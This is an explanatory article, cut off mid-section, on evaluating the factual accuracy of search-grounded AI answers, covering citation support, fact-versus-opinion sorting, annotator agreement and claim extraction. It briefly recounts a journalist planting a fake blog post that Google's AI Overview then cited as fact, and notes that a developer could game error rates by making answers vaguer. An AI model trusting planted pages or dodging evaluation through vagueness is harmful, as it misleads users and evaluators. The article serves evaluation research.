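# Measuring the factual accuracy of search-grounded language model answers, with facts separated from opinions

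## What does it mean for a search-grounded answer to be accurate?

A search-grounded answer is one that a language model writes after retrieving web pages, usually with links to them. ChatGPT produces such answers when it searches, and Google shows them as AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results page. Readers can use the links to check an answer but rarely do, so evaluators check answers on a large scale and often publish a single percentage for accuracy.

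The meaning of an accuracy percentage depends on what the evaluators checked. They can check whether a claim is true or whether the linked page supports it, and an answer can do well on one and badly on the other. Not everything in an answer can be checked, because answers mix facts with judgements, forecasts and advice. For example, no web page can settle whether a museum is worth the ticket price.

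### How a search-grounded answer comes about

Engineers call the arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It starts with a search query, which often differs from what the user typed. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher asking for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after looking at the results, search for "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google's guide for website owners describes query fan-out, in which the model sends several searches at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these include searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

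The search engine returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a line or two of text from the page). The model must take a further action to read the page. OpenAI's developer guide lists three things a model can do with the search tool: run a search, open a page, or look for something within a page. The model can stop after the search. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, logged how GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, used its own web search. It opened no page in 53.6% of the episodes.

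The model then writes the answer, drawing on the retrieved text and on what it learned in training. Where the two disagree, the model does not always follow the retrieved text. Finally, it adds links, but OpenAI notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites. Someone who sees only the finished answer can't tell which page, if any, a given sentence came from.

Errors can occur at each of these points. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a paper on repairing such systems automatically, sorts failures by the earliest step that went wrong. The model may search for the wrong person or for something too vague. A sensible search may fail to find the evidence. Or the search may find the evidence, but the model draws the wrong conclusion from it.

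Reading the search results is another weak point. In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, restricted to PayPal's own site, got 18 results, opened none and answered yes, with a link to paypal.com. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March.

Opening the right page would probably have helped often, but not always. The same team gave smaller models outdated claims about sports. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 when it had to find the right page in a list of results, and none when the experimenters pasted that page into the prompt. The weaker qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt. The team also examined qwen3-8b's internal computation in cases where it named a footballer's old club despite having the current page. The new club was ahead partway through the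 model's layers (its successive stages of computation), but the old club overtook it in the last few. So the evidence had some effect on the model, but not enough to change its answer.

A model can also find the right page and misreport it. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, gives the example of someone who asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google's overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma as an inductee, but stated that there was no record of his induction. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) documents the same fault in reference lists, where models located the correct paper but copied its details incorrectly.

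Choosing a source is a separate step from reporting what it says. On a medical question, one model may link to a government health agency and another to a wellness blog, and the two answers can look identical. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong et al., 2026) used a language model to score 761,495 citations. It found a page whose purpose clashed with the question in 5.1% of citations, a type of source too weak for the subject in 27.1%, and a sentence that distorted the page in 30.6%. If these faults were independent, all three would occur together in 0.051 × 0.271 × 0.306, or about 0.42%, of citations, which matches the observed rate. This suggests that a well-chosen source is little assurance that the answer reports it accurately. Among the ten models in the study, gpt-5 tended to choose suitable sources and misreport them, while claude-haiku did roughly the reverse.

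### Correct, and supported by its citation

A claim is correct if it is true according to the verification source, which is whatever the evaluator checks it against. A claim is supported by its citation if the page the answer links to backs it, whether or not the claim is true.

The height of the Eiffel Tower shows that a source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. In March 2022 a helicopter hoisted a new antenna to the top, raising the tower's height from 324 to 330 metres, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *The Eiffel Tower grows even taller, thanks to new antenna* (2022). Suppose an answer gives the height as 330 metres and links to Zeitoun's *Who Built the Eiffel Tower?* (2016), an article in the magazine of the French research agency CNRS. The claim is true, but the article can't support it, because it describes the tower only as "more than 300 meters high" and appeared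 six years before the antenna was added. Now suppose another answer gives the height as 324 metres and links to a guidebook page from 2021 that gives the same figure. The page fully supports the claim, but the claim is false because the tower has grown since the page was published.

The PayPal answer made a false claim because it relied on an outdated page. Other pages are false from the start. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, with himself as the winner. A day later, according to the Miami Herald, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory. Google's system had found a relevant page and reported its contents accurately, so the answer would pass a test of citation support.

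Some evaluations deliberately measure whether a source supports an answer, without judging whether the source is correct. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) told its raters to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and left that to a separate task. Similarly, the judging prompt in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) instructs the judge to check whether the specific facts, numbers and dates in a passage appear on the linked page. The judge assigns a 1 if they do and a 0 if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them unverifiable.

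The 0-or-1 prompt gives a 0 both to a link whose page never mentions the claim and to one whose page contradicts it. The first is a poor reference, but the second suggests that the answer may be wrong. Walters and colleagues count only contradictions, so on the same set of answers their method would find fewer bad citations than the 0-or-1 prompt. Some links neither clearly omit the claim nor clearly contradict it. Google's overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page with no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

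Papers use the same terms for different properties, so anyone comparing two papers has to check the definitions first. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a "correct" citation as one whose document supports the statement, which is the property described here as support. It defines a "faithful" citation as one that reflects how the model actually arrived at the answer. If a model writes a sentence from memory and then finds a page that agrees, the claim is supported but the citation is unfaithful. Walters and colleagues, though, use "unfaithful" for a citation whose page contradicts the answer.

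### Complete, and consistent

An answer can be free of errors because it contains almost nothing. A check for completeness, meaning whether the answer includes what the question called for, catches this. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measures completeness separately from error in its test of questions about images. Human annotators list the facts essential to a good response, and a judge model then gives one verdict on whether the response covers them and another on whether anything in it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge.

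One question in the test shows a locomotive and asks what it is and when it was introduced. The response named the locomotive but got the year wrong, so it covered one of the two essential facts. A description of a mural covered all four essential facts but still failed, because it said the artist's signature was in white on the painting when it is in black below. Models can also rank differently on coverage and on avoiding contradictions. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.7% of responses against 58.8%) but covered the essential facts less often (59.9% against 67.7%).

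An answer is consistent if it agrees with what the assistant wrote in earlier turns, but this agreement is not evidence that the answer is true. If the first reply names the wrong architect for a building, a later reply that names the right one is inconsistent with it. An evaluator who rewards only consistency will therefore prefer a reply that repeats the error.

### Measuring accuracy in five steps

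Studies differ in nearly every detail, but the measurement comes down to this:

1. **Split the answer into statements.** A statement is any single assertion, judgement, forecast or piece of advice. "The tower, which opened in 1889, is 330 metres tall" contains two.
2. **Set opinions aside.** These are statements whose acceptance depends on tastes, values or a standard on which reasonable people differ. What remains are factual claims, and those that the available evidence could confirm or refute are the checkable claims.
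3. **Find evidence.** The verification source might be a reference answer, an encyclopedia, fresh search results, an expert or the cited pages themselves. An evaluator who looks only at the cited pages is measuring support, and needs something else to measure truth.
4. **Judge.** A person or a language model compares each claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. Where the evidence neither confirms nor refutes the claim, the verdict is "unverifiable".
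5. **Compute a rate.** The claim error rate is the share of checked claims that the judge found wrong, and the answer error rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim. Take ten answers with ten checked claims each, and five errors among them. The claim error rate is 5%. The answer error rate is 10% if all five errors sit in one answer and 50% if they sit in five.

Oumi, an AI company, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times, checking both whether each overview was correct and whether its cited sources supported it. Oumi entered more than 4,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published with their answers, into Google. For each question, it took a screenshot of the overview and downloaded the passages it linked to. GPT-5 compared the overview with the known answer, and HallOumi++, a model that Oumi built for the purpose, compared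 every claim in the overview with the cited passages. People checked a small sample of both models' results by hand. About 91% of the overviews were correct, and 39% were both correct and fully supported.

Those figures are not directly comparable, because Oumi judged correctness only on the one fact requested in the question but judged support on every claim in the overview. An overview that gets the requested date right and adds two false details therefore counts as correct. Oumi did not check whether the other claims were true, so its results don't show how many of the unsupported ones were also wrong.

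### A sample answer

An invented example gives the five steps something to work on. A user asks an assistant about the Eiffel Tower and whether to go and see it, and the reply contains seven statements:

- (a) It opened in 1889.
- (b) It is 330 metres tall.
- (c) Gustave Eiffel drew the first design himself.
- (d) It is the most beautiful structure in Paris.
- (e) Leading artists publicly protested against it in 1887.
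- (f) It is too expensive to visit.
- (g) Visitor numbers will rise next year.

Statement (c) is deliberately false. According to Zeitoun, who interviewed the historian Bertrand Lemoine, two engineers at Eiffel's company, Émile Nouguier and Maurice Koechlin, designed the 300-metre tower. Chemins de mémoire's *The Eiffel Tower*, a page on a French government history site, also credits the two with the idea and dates it to June 1884. Eiffel showed little interest until the architect Stephen Sauvestre embellished the design. Eiffel then registered a patent in his own name and the two engineers' names, and later bought them out, which may be part of why the false statement sounds right.

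## Which statements are objective facts and which are opinions?

Evaluators need to sort the seven statements about the Eiffel Tower before looking anything up. Sorting takes two tests, which evaluators often merge into a single question, such as whether someone could prove the statement. The values test separates factual claims from opinions by whether a statement's truth depends on anyone's tastes or values. The evidence test identifies the checkable claims, which are those an evaluator could settle with the evidence they can get.

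Whether a statement is objective is a separate question from whether it can be checked. "Gustave Eiffel drank coffee on the morning the tower opened" is true or false regardless of anyone's opinion, but probably no surviving record shows which. "The tower is too expensive to visit" is an opinion because it depends on what a visit is worth to the visitor, but it rests on a ticket price that anyone can look up.

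| Statement | Does its truth depend on tastes or values? | Could evidence settle it today? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) It opened in 1889 | No | Yes | Checkable claim |
| (b) It is 330 metres tall | No | Yes | Checkable claim |
| (c) Eiffel drew the first design himself | No | Yes | Checkable claim (false) |
| (d) It is the most beautiful structure in Paris | Yes | No | Opinion |
| (e) Leading artists protested in 1887 | No, apart from "leading" | Yes | Checkable claim |
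| (f) It is too expensive to visit | Yes | Only the price | Opinion that rests on a checkable fact |
| (g) Visitor numbers will rise next year | No | No | Factual claim, not yet checkable |

Statement (c) is a factual claim even though it is false, which is easy to get wrong because in everyday speech a "fact" is something true. Amy Mitchell, who directed a large American survey on the subject, explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that her team asked whether evidence could prove or disprove a statement, not whether the statement was accurate. *Fact-opinion differentiation*, an analysis of a later survey, gives the example of a news outlet that misreads an unemployment rate of 4.4% as 44%. The outlet has made an incorrect statement of fact, not expressed an opinion.

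The error rate depends on which statements are classified as facts. Under the rulings in the table, the judge checks four claims and finds one wrong, a claim error rate of 25%. A stricter evaluator might exclude (e) because "leading" is a judgement, leaving one error in three claims, or 33%. A more lenient one might also send (f) and (g) to the judge. If the judge finds both correct, the rate is one in six, or 17%.

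### Four sets of rules

Most written rules for this kind of sorting come from fact-checking and journalism research. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes the data behind ClaimBuster, a system that picks out claims for fact-checkers. Coders sorted 23,533 sentences spoken by candidates in US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016 into three classes. Check-worthy factual sentences (24% of the total) make claims whose truth the public would care about, such as the number of jobs lost in the last month. Unimportant factual sentences (10%) make claims that few would care about, such as "I was Governor of Georgia for four years." Non-factual sentences (about 66%) include opinions, promises and many questions.

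Whether the public cares about a claim is separate from both tests. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) worked with the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and left importance out because they considered it an editorial judgement that shifts with the news. Claims about the EU, for example, mattered more after the 2016 referendum. Journalists' choices suggest that they were right. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) compared what nine sources had fact-checked in four debates of the 2016 US campaign. Of 5,415 sentences, at least one source picked 880, at least five picked 57, and all nine picked one. The journalists were deciding what to write about, without a shared rule, so some of this variation must come from limited time and space.

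Full Fact's annotators choose among seven categories: personal experience, quantities, correlation or causation, laws and rules, predictions, other claims, and sentences that are not claims. The researchers then reduce these to a yes-or-no label. An early version had a category for opinions, but the team dropped it because it sometimes forced annotators to make political judgements.

*A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (Antici, Galassi and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules for the subjectivity task in CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software. Under these rules, a sentence is subjective if personal feelings, tastes or opinions shape its content. Signs include explicit opinions, sarcasm, exhortations, demeaning expressions, and rhetorical figures such as hyperbole.

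These rules concern how the writer expresses something and do not include the evidence test. One of their subjective examples calls it "a sad truth" that many villages in a region of Portugal are dying, although population figures could check most of that sentence. "The second I saw him, I felt a jolt of connection" is one of their objective examples, because Antici and colleagues reason that writers are the best source on their own feelings. Full Fact sets aside personal statements such as "I can't save for a deposit" because no public information could confirm them. An evaluator who used the CheckThat! rules to find checkable claims would therefore keep some uncheckable statements about feelings and discard some checkable statements that are worded subjectively.

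Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, the survey that Mitchell directed, used a simpler scheme. A statement is factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, and an opinion if it rests on the values and beliefs of its source and evidence could not definitively settle it. Neither definition covers a statement that has nothing to do with values but that nobody can settle. Pew called such statements "borderline", along with those too vague to test.

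### Hard cases

**Reported opinions.** "Critics called it ugly" contains an opinion, but the statement is about the critics. The CheckThat! rules count it as objective because the writer only reports the judgement, and a newspaper of the period could confirm it. The argument for counting it as an opinion is that readers come away thinking the tower is ugly, and an assistant could get any opinion past the evaluator by adding "critics say". It is probably better to check only whether the critics said it. If the reported content is itself factual, like the guidebook's outdated height, the evaluator has to check that as well.

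Trained coders also find such sentences hard to classify. In one ClaimBuster sentence, John F. Kennedy's opponent recounts what Kennedy had said about "trigger-happy Republicans". The best coders skipped it six times, and it took 14 labels to classify it as check-worthy.

**Vague evaluations.** Words like "expensive", "significant" and "safe" imply a threshold without stating it. One statement that Pew classified as factual was that the Islamic State group (ISIS) lost "a significant portion" of its territory in Iraq and Syria in 2017. *Fact-opinion differentiation* reused the statement and concluded in retrospect that it was borderline, but still counted it as factual because ISIS had lost 95% of its territory by the end of that year and few people would call that insignificant. Of the 129 respondents who classified the other eleven statements correctly, only seven called this one an opinion.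 But if ISIS had lost 10%, the statement would have been open to dispute. An evaluator may therefore have to look up the answer before deciding whether the claim is checkable.

The CheckThat! rules count a sentence calling past travel to Japan "notoriously expensive" as objective because it states a factual conclusion without taking a stance. "Too expensive" in statement (f) is an opinion because it compares the price with what the visit is worth. "The water is safe to drink" is checkable if it means that the water meets the legal limits. If no standard is stated or obvious, it is an opinion that depends on how much risk a person is willing to accept.

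The schemes disagree most openly about forecasts. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 4,568 claims that fact-checkers had investigated, excludes personal opinions and unverifiable statements about the future. Pew treated a forecast about counter-terrorism policy as borderline because nobody yet knows what the policy would do. Full Fact counts predictions as claims, and so does the annotation guideline in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024) if they are verifiable. ClaimBuster's coders classed a candidate's promise of energy independence as non-factual, presumably because a promise states an intention.

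People who exclude forecasts apply the evidence test to what is known today, while those who include them care more that the outcome won't depend on anyone's values. The philosopher John Corvino, in The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Fact/Opinion Distinction*, lists "A Democrat will win the presidency in 2016" among the statements that people call opinions. It turned out to be false, regardless of anyone's values. Statement (g) is the same kind of claim. An evaluator can mark it unverifiable now, or keep it and score it when the figures come out. If the answer attributes the forecast to someone, the evaluator can check the attribution immediately.

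Causal claims pass the values test because whether one thing caused another doesn't depend on taste. Full Fact gives them their own category, which includes false claims ("Tetanus vaccine causes infertility") and denials of a link. Under the guideline in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, only explicit causal claims count. "This is why the beaches haven't closed in Florida" is excluded because it never states the reason. ClaimBuster's experts labelled a candidate's complaint that the country had suffered "because we haven't had leadership" as opinion, even though it states a cause, since both the cause and the effect are judgements.

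Causal claims call for caution because evidence for a cause is harder to find than evidence for an event. Medical researchers can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but nobody can observe how many tourists would have come to Paris without the Eiffel Tower. An evaluator can check separately whether tourism grew and whether the tower caused the growth. Visitor figures might confirm the first claim, while the second stays unverifiable.

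**Advice** counts as opinion because what people should do depends on what they want, so no source can settle it. "The West should arm Ukraine faster" is subjective under the CheckThat! rules, and "We need to cut the business tax rate in America" is non-factual in ClaimBuster. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which extracts claims automatically, also excludes advice.

Advice can be plainly wrong once the goal is fixed. When someone asks how to lower a fever safely, the answer depends little on taste, and a wrong dose could do more harm than a wrong date. Excluding all advice would miss some of the most dangerous errors. A reasonable compromise is to extract the factual claim that the advice relies on, such as the maximum safe dose, and check that.

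Models also treat advice differently from facts. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), simulated users challenged the answers of 14 models that had no access to search. The models deferred to an outside expert or source in 28% of replies about advice and 57% of those about health advice, but in only 6% of those about facts. Sending the user to a doctor may be sensible, but it gives an evaluator little to check.

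**Definitions.** Full Fact and the guideline in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* both count definitions as claims, since a dictionary or a statute can confirm them. The objection is that a definition is a convention, and two people can use a word differently without either being mistaken. One of Full Fact's examples is that the unemployed are only those actively looking for work. That may match a statistical office's definition but not what a neighbour means by the word. Such a statement can be checked when the answer makes clear whose definition it is giving. Ordinary figures can also depend on definitions, since the tower is 330 metres tall only if its antenna is counted.

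**A claim can be factual even when experts disagree about it.** Philosophy Now's *Facts and Opinions* makes this point with the question of whether Lee Harvey Oswald killed John F. Kennedy. People on both sides have reasons and some evidence, but their dispute has no bearing on what happened. The claim is factual, though it remains uncertain whether the evidence settles it. Calling such claims opinions would misclassify them, even if it spared the evaluator from taking sides.

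Schlichtkrull and colleagues have a verdict for such claims. Besides "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", they use a label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, which covers between 6% and 8% of claims in each part of their data. An answer can also describe the dispute itself, as in "historians disagree about the date", which is a checkable claim. But experts sometimes agree on the evidence and differ over the standard for judging it. Two doctors may accept the same figures for a drug's benefits and side effects and still disagree on whether it is worth taking. A flat statement that it is worth taking is therefore an opinion, even when it comes from an expert.

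### How well people agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between labelers with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha or a version of kappa. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When trained people independently label statements as fact or opinion, their agreement tends to be about midway between 0 and 1.

Antici and colleagues used seven annotators, all with backgrounds in linguistics or computing. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.40 in a first trial on 270 sentences. In a second trial, half of the annotators saw the article around each sentence and half saw the sentence alone. Alpha was 0.38 with the article and 0.53 without it. Discussion revealed that annotators were more inclined to call an ambiguous sentence subjective when its neighbours clearly were. The second trial had only 70 sentences, so chance may account for part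 of the gap, but the team then had its annotators label sentences without the surrounding article.

For the final collection of 1,049 sentences, alpha was 0.51 when the annotators worked separately and 0.83 after each pair discussed its disagreements. The higher figure suggests that two people can usually reach a common answer, but a different pair might not reach the same one, so 0.51 is the better guide to how reliable a lone rater will be.

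Later rounds of the competition used the same rules, and agreement between annotators was no higher. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.43 for new English sentences, 0.53 for Italian and 0.36 for Greek. The same three annotators labelled the German sentences in 2024 and 2025, but their kappa fell from 0.70 to 0.55, probably because the new sentences were harder.

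ClaimBuster's figures look much better, partly because of how its coders were selected. The coders trained on 40 sentences with explanations. About one in ten of the sentences they then saw was a hidden test that three experts had already labelled. The best coders got only 5% of these tests wrong, but Arslan and colleagues had picked those 101 coders from 405 participants largely because they did well on the tests. The experts had also agreed on every test sentence, which probably excluded the least clear ones. About one in five of the ordinary sentences were skipped by at least one of the best coders.

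People without training do worse. In early 2018 the Pew Research Center showed 5,035 American adults five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline statements. Of these adults, 26% classified all five factual statements correctly and 35% classified all five opinions correctly. Someone guessing would achieve either about 3% of the time. At least three of the five factual statements were classified correctly by 72%, and at least three of the five opinions by 78%, each of which a guesser would manage half the time. Of the borderline statements, 74% called the forecast about counter-terrorism an opinion, and 66% said the same of a claim that voter fraud had "undermined" election results.

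Respondents' answers tended to follow their political loyalties. Among Democrats, 89% classed the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States as factual, compared with 63% of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to class as factual the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the economy (37%, compared with 17% of Republicans).

*Fact-opinion differentiation* used ten of Pew's statements and two new ones in a 2019 US survey. Nearly half of the respondents (45.7%) sorted the statements no better than chance. Only 26% recognised "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" as a statement of fact. The analysis suggests that many people knew it was wrong and took it for an opinion that others are entitled to hold. Education and political knowledge reduced random mistakes but had little effect on partisan ones, so evaluators can't assume that well-informed raters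 will sort political statements neutrally. *That's just, like, your opinion*, a survey in ten European countries, found that people there also had considerable difficulty classifying statements about the European Union.

The surveys compare the public's answers with an answer key, whereas the CheckThat! figures compare annotators with one another. Both suggest that evaluators need written rules and more than one rater per statement. Some researchers use a scale instead of two categories. In a pilot for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators rated whole texts this way. They placed ten opinion pieces towards the subjective end and five news stories from the public broadcaster towards the objective end, while five news stories from a right-wing outlet were spread between the two. A scale records doubt that a yes-or-no label would hide, but an evaluator still has to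 pick a cut-off to decide what goes to the judge.

### The objection that fact and opinion are not opposites

Low agreement might mean that people need better training, or it might mean that the distinction itself is confused. Corvino argues for the second. People can sort examples readily ("There is beer in my refrigerator" is a fact, "Genocide is wrong" an opinion) but struggle to name the principle they are using. He goes through the usual candidates and finds a counterexample to each:

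- Facts can't simply be true statements, since factual claims are sometimes false and people put their opinions forward as true.
- They can't be the objective ones, because whether God created the earth is an objective matter and most people file it under opinion.
- They can't be the uncontroversial ones, or the earth's orbit around the sun would be a fact for modern Europeans and not for medieval ones.
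- Provability has a similar problem, since an argument that convinces one person may leave another unmoved.

He argues that "fact versus opinion" blends three other distinctions: between reality and beliefs about it, between matters that depend on minds and matters that don't, and between describing the world and evaluating it. Hutchins and Kelley (2023), in *Fact and Opinion*, likewise conclude that no single criterion separates the two, and that both terms have several dimensions. Econlib's *Hopefully you can't separate facts from opinions…* criticizes news outlets across the political spectrum for uncritically accepting the dichotomy in Pew's survey.

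Corvino's repaired version defines a statement of fact as one that has objective content and good evidence behind it, and a statement of opinion as one that has subjective content or lacks good evidence. These definitions may suit a debate, where the aim is to stop people from accepting unsupported claims, but they would make a measurement of accuracy useless. The claim that Eiffel drew the first design himself has poor evidence behind it, so it would count as an opinion and the evaluator would set it aside. The same would happen to nearly every other false claim, and the error rate would fall towards zero however bad the answers were.

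An evaluator can concede most of the objection, because measuring errors requires only a rule that two raters can apply to the same statement, such as "name the evidence that would show this to be wrong", and not a theory of facts. The rule works whether or not moral claims are objective, as many philosophers hold they are. "Genocide is wrong" isn't counted because no reference work or measurement could settle it, but leaving it out doesn't imply that it is a matter of taste. Corvino advises dropping the label "opinion" and asking what reasons people have for their claims, which is close to asking what evidence bears on them.

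The reply works, but it makes what counts as checkable depend on the evaluator's sources, time and expertise. Someone with access to company archives can check claims that someone with only a search engine can't, so the two will compute their error rates over different sets of claims. Corvino's point about provability is therefore still a problem in practice. An evaluator can limit this problem by publishing the rule, the sources and examples of the hard cases.

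### What escapes the count

Excluding opinions also hides faults that matter to readers. Suppose someone asks whether to visit the tower, and the answer correctly reports the ticket price, the length of the queue and a recent closure, but doesn't mention the view from the top. The error rate is zero, but the selection of facts steers the reader away from visiting. Checking claims one at a time can't detect this because each claim is correct.

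Framing can mislead within a single sentence too. An answer could say that visitor numbers "collapsed" one year without mentioning that a strike had closed the tower for several weeks. Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed their cherry-picking verdict partly for claims like this, which are technically true but leave out important context. A judge limited to "right" and "wrong" would have to either accept the claim or mark it wrong despite its technical accuracy.

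An answer can also present an opinion as fact. "It is the most beautiful structure in Paris" has the same form as "It opened in 1889", so a reader may take both as findings from the linked pages. Public broadcasters who test news assistants score the mixing of opinion with fact as a separate fault, which a plain claim error rate does not show.

Evaluators can also lose facts if they discard whole sentences. Discarding the CheckThat! example about dying Portuguese villages would remove its checkable content. ClaimBuster's experts, by contrast, kept a sentence that mixed fact and opinion. When a candidate said that everybody understood the country was in its worst financial crisis since the Great Depression, they labeled the sentence check-worthy because of its factual part.

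A developer who tuned a model to lower this kind of error rate could also do so by making its answers vaguer. "A towering achievement that draws huge crowds" is less likely to be counted as an error than a specific height and visitor count. A completeness check would catch some of this, as would reporting how many statements the evaluator set aside, which is three out of seven in the sample answer.

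## How are checkable claims extracted from an answer?

In a real answer, the seven statements about the Eiffel Tower might appear as four sentences: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and is 330 metres tall. Gustave Eiffel drew the first design himself. It is the most beautiful structure in Paris, although leading artists publicly protested against it in 1887. It is too expensive to visit, but visitor numbers will rise next year." An evaluator has to split this text into separate claims before checking them. In large evaluations, a language model usually does this. The judge then typically receives the extracted claims without the original answer, so it can't detect claims that the extractor missed or distorted.

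Checking whole sentences is simpler than checking individual claims, but one wrong detail makes the whole sentence count as wrong. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash both ways and found that 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were. They left out subjective claims but not subjective sentences, which probably explains part of the gap. Claims are also easier to grade consistently. When GPT-4o regraded a sample of what Gemini had graded, their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 to 0.84 on claims and 0.63 to 0.70 on sentences.

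### The steps on the sample answer

Ordinary software can split an answer into sentences, but lists cause trouble because an item may be unclear without the line that introduces the list. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a bullet point that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources," which could be a recommendation or something a particular company did.

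The extractor then keeps only the checkable claims. Everything in the first two sentences of the sample answer is checkable. The third combines an opinion about beauty with a factual claim about a protest, so the extractor keeps only the claim about the protest. It drops the last sentence, which contains only a forecast and an opinion that gives no ticket price to check. An evaluator who keeps the forecast to score later has to replace "next year" with the actual year.

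What remains has to make sense to a judge who hasn't read the answer. "It" becomes "the Eiffel Tower", and "the first design" becomes "the first design of the Eiffel Tower". The height needs a date as well, because it changed in 2022. That leaves four claims:

- The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889.
- The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall [when the assistant wrote the answer].
- Gustave Eiffel himself drew the first design of the Eiffel Tower.
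- Leading artists publicly protested against the Eiffel Tower in 1887.

The sample answer contains no duplicates, but answers often end by repeating their main points. If this one ended with a line praising "Eiffel's own design", the same error would count twice, and the error rate would rise from one in four to two in five.

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) automates the last two steps with simple rules. In its worked example, a sentence states that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921. A model splits the sentence at "and", which leaves "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" as the second claim. One rule checks that every name, date and number in the sentence appears somewhere in the list of claims. The list passes because Einstein's name is in the first claim. A separate check detects the pronoun in the second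 claim and replaces it with his name.

To find duplicates, the program converts each claim into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If two claims have a similarity of 0.92 or more, it removes one of them. The two Einstein claims score 0.41, so both stay. A threshold like this could hide a contradiction within an answer. For example, the program might well treat "The tower is 330 metres tall" and "the tower is 324 metres tall" as duplicates because their wording is nearly identical, and delete one of them.

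### VeriScore: keeping only what can be verified

Earlier automatic methods, such as FActScore and SAFE, split everything in a text into short statements and assumed that all of them could be checked. This works well for biographies, which consist mostly of names, dates and jobs, but less well for other answers. In an example from Song and colleagues, a model explains in simple terms why beetroot is red, and SAFE extracts the claim "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape." No source will confirm this simile, so it may lower the answer's score.

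VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Under its definition, a verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with any details of place, time or relation that a reader needs to identify the things involved, and a reliable external source such as Wikipedia could confirm it. An event is a change, as in "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S.", and a state is a standing condition, such as a town being in a particular county. The definition excludes personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions.

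Under this definition, a claim need not be as small as possible, because splitting some assertions loses part of their meaning. One of the team's examples is that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. Separate claims about the impeachment and the later practice would leave out the link between them, which is the point of the sentence.

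VeriScore gives the model one sentence of the answer at a time, along with up to three sentences before it, one after it, and the user's question. The model extracts claims only from the current sentence and uses the rest to work out what the pronouns refer to. In the sample answer, the context for the third sentence includes the opening sentence, which shows that the artists were protesting against the tower. FActScore had no such step, and produced claims like "His notable film credits include The Game" without naming the actor.

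Song and colleagues compared VeriScore's claim extraction with SAFE's on 15 texts from each of eight collections, including Wikipedia articles, history answers and short stories. For each text, three raters picked the list of claims that covered more of the verifiable content and included less unverifiable content. They preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of the 360 judgements, and all three agreed on 99 of the 120 comparisons.

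The result is less one-sided than it looks because the instructions rewarded leaving out unverifiable content, which VeriScore was built to do. To save time and money, the team also ran SAFE without its final step, a relevance check that removes some claims. They had found that this check removes verifiable claims too, so including it might not have helped SAFE. The study shows that VeriScore's lists are cleaner than SAFE's, but a rater comparing two lists can easily overlook a fact that is missing from both.

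### Claimify: setting ambiguous sentences aside

Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft Research built Claimify, an extractor that processes each sentence in three stages, each with its own prompt.

In the **selection** stage, a model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It can discard the sentence, keep it whole, or rewrite it with only the verifiable parts, as with the sentence about beauty and the protest.

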